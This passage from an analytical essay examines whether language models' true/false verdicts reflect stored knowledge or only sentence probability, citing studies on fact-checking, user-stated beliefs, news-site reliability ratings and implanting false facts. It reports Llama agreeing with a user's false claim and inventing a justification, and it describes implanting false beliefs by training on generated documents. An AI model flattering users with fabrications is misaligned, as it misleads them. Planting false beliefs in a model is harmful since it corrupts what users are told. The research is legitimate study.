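If a model's verdict only reflected how probable the sentence is, it shouldn't separate true claims from false ones better than that probability does. On claims about companies, Llama's verdict did much better, with an AUROC of 0.895 against 0.749 for the probability. It did so despite a disadvantage, since "TRUE" and "FALSE" only sort claims into two groups, while the probability can rank every claim. For example, a model that accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones gets an AUROC of 0.70 for its verdicts, even if its internal scores rank the claims better.

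This is decent evidence against the next-token account, but Llama wrote an explanation before each verdict, and some of its advantage may come from that text. The results also vary widely between sets. The verdict did slightly worse than the sentence probability on the claims that human fact-checkers had examined, which are closest to what people would ask an assistant to check. There were only 349 of these claims, so the difference may not mean much, but the results on them show no sign of an ability beyond judging how likely a sentence is.

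Search results improved the model's verdicts on claims that fact-checkers had reviewed, but not on claims about cities or companies. This makes sense if the model lacked information about the fact-checked claims but could judge them well once it had the relevant facts. However, some of the search results may have been fact-checkers' articles that already gave the verdict.

The worst results were on the set with 25 languages. Llama's verdicts were close to guessing, and even GPT-4.1 reached only 0.628. Unfamiliar languages can't be the whole explanation, since Llama did much better on the same claims when given search results. Vazhentsev and colleagues report that asking for a verdict in words led to refusals or similar responses on up to 58% of non-English inputs, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the information.

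The methods that use sentence probability did worst on the PopQA claims about the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, whereas INTRA was more accurate than every other method at all levels of popularity. INTRA's accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that Llama knew the rare facts. The PopQA claims were Llama's own answers, rewritten as statements, and Cheang and colleagues found that unsure guesses can be detected quite well from hidden states. A probe could therefore reject a claim about an obscure person just because the model recalls almost nothing about that person.

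Claims from long answers were harder to judge than simple sentences about cities, but claims near the end of an answer were no harder to judge than earlier ones and no more likely to be false. The methods were applied to each claim without the surrounding text, so these results don't show how well a model could check a whole article at once.

### When the user has an opinion

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can distinguish what a speaker believes from what is true. They collected 500 true sentences, wrote a false version of each by altering it, and used all 1,000 in 13 kinds of question. They tested 15 models, including some from the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families.

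In one example, a user who believed that a group of flamingos is called a "conspiracy" asked whether this was true. Llama 3 70B correctly replied that the group is called a "flamboyance", but it still agreed with the user, saying that people also commonly call it a "conspiracy" and giving the made-up reason that flamingos are secretive and coordinated.

GPT-4o made the opposite mistake. A user said they believed that "octothorpe" was another name for the % symbol, then asked whether they believed this. The correct answer is yes, since the user had just said so, but GPT-4o answered no because an octothorpe is the # symbol. On questions about the user's own belief, the models' average accuracy was above 90% when the belief was true and 54.4% when it was false. When the false belief was someone else's, it was 80.7%.

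Suzgun and colleagues rightly treat these as failures to understand the question. But such failures would be surprising in a system that only follows wording, because the prompt states the belief and then repeats it almost word for word. In the octothorpe example, the model seems to have relied on a stored fact instead of the prompt. The models may have taken the question as a clumsy request for a fact-check, since people rarely ask what they themselves believe. That would also explain why the models did better with other people's beliefs.

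The models were also sensitive to how confidently the user spoke. They correctly confirmed 85.7% of true statements presented plainly and 92.1% of those introduced with "I know". This could be a sign of better judgement or just a greater tendency to say yes. Signal detection theory, which Kumaran and colleagues applied to Gemma, shows how to separate the two. Suppose the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart, and a user's opinion lowers the cutoff for agreeing by one standard deviation:

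| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral question, cutoff at the midpoint | 84% | 16% |
| User states the claim as their opinion | 98% | 50% |

In the second row, the model agrees with half of the false claims but still distinguishes true claims from false ones exactly as well as before. Agreeing with a user's mistake is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks its own information. To learn whether pressure weakens the model's judgement or only moves the cutoff, researchers would have to compare its answers on both true and false claims, with and without the user's opinion.

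The models in this study date from 2024, and the users stated their opinion only once. The results don't show what current models do when a user keeps insisting.

### Rating a newspaper by its reputation

People also ask models which sources to trust. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) had six models rate 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable from their homepage text, then compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites by fixed criteria. The models recognized 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and Llama 4 Maverick rated 35% of those unreliable.

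Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on word associations and statistical regularities rather than reason about the content. They call the result "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Other work on epistemia goes further. A member of the group wrote in Scientific American that models correlate where humans judge, and *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes language models as systems that complete patterns without forming beliefs or models of the world.

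One piece of evidence is that the models did nearly as well without the homepages. Gemini 1.5 Flash got an F1 score of 0.78 with only a site's web address and 0.86 with the page. (F1 combines the share of a model's positive classifications that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.) GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 with the address and 0.79 with the page.

This result shows that the models can rate a site without evaluating its content. Associations with the words on the page can't explain the ratings, because a web address contains very few words. The model must have stored something about the outlet, as Loru and colleagues acknowledge when they mention prior knowledge. Someone who trusts a familiar newspaper without rereading it is also using what they know. In both cases, that knowledge may be little more than the outlet's reputation, which is what other people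 say about it.

The researchers also asked the models for keywords to explain their ratings. Words such as "transparency" tended to appear with reliable sites, and "conspiracy" and the names of politicians with unreliable ones. But a model can list a word that had no influence on its rating. To show that a word matters, researchers would have to change it on the page and see whether the rating changes.

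The political pattern is better evidence of a shortcut. The models were more likely to reject reliable sites on the right than those in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues think this may be because extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text. If so, the models use a cue that is informative on average but unfair to some sites. But that cue could be either the language on the page or information about the outlet in the training data.

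In a further experiment, 50 people and a system of Gemini agents followed the same procedure on 27 Italian news sites. Both usually ranked factual accuracy as the most important criterion. The researchers attribute this to understanding and reasoning in people and to word associations in the model, but the rankings alone can't show that the explanations differ. The people's ratings also showed little relation to NewsGuard's, so human judgement wasn't a very demanding standard here.

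A better test would pair the homepage text of a reliable site with the address of an unreliable one, and vice versa. If the model's ratings followed the address, that would show that it relies on reputation. If they followed the text, researchers could then change the tone and political vocabulary of the articles while keeping the facts the same. The existing results show that the ratings can be right without the model checking the articles, but they don't show that the ratings depend only on words.

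### Training a false fact into a model

The most direct way to test whether verdicts depend on stored information is to change that information. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models adopted them. They compared stating the false fact in the prompt, editing the model's weights directly, and training the model on many generated documents that treat the false fact as true.

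A model that has only learned a new phrase should repeat it when asked directly and answer other questions as before. The researchers therefore checked whether the false fact affected answers several logical steps away, such as rough numerical estimates. They also challenged the model's claims, asked it to examine them critically, and used probes to compare the implanted facts with ones the model had learned normally.

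Training on documents often implanted false facts deeply enough that they behaved much like genuine knowledge, while prompting and direct editing did not. But false facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained fragile, and probes could distinguish them from true ones.

In the Obama example, this would be like training a model on documents that give Chicago as his birthplace, then asking which state he was born in. If the documents never mentioned the state, the answer "Illinois" would suggest that the model had used the new birthplace. Successful implants of this kind support the view that a model uses stored information, because they are hard to explain if its answers depend only on the usual wording.

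They also show that that information has little to do with truth. The documents were false, and in many cases the model reasoned from them as it would from a real fact. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that models show no preference for correct answers over equally common errors that follow a consistent rule. But the implants that failed suggest that repetition may be less effective when a claim conflicts with much of what a model has learned, which could give the model some protection against popular errors of that kind.

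### A conclusion that nobody had published

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported. The model can't have copied its conclusion from prevailing opinion, because its training text would have presented the question as open and Erdős as believing the limit held.

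This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a system trained to predict text can only return what people already say. It also shows a way around the problem of the predictor that does not reveal the cure for Alzheimer's disease, since this model stated a result that would have been an unlikely continuation of any earlier text.

However, the model reached its conclusion through a long chain of reasoning, and mathematicians could check the finished proof without relying on the model's opinion of it. A model that has to answer "True" or "False" immediately can't reason this way. If asked for a one-word verdict on the conjecture before it started work, the same model might well have agreed with Erdős.
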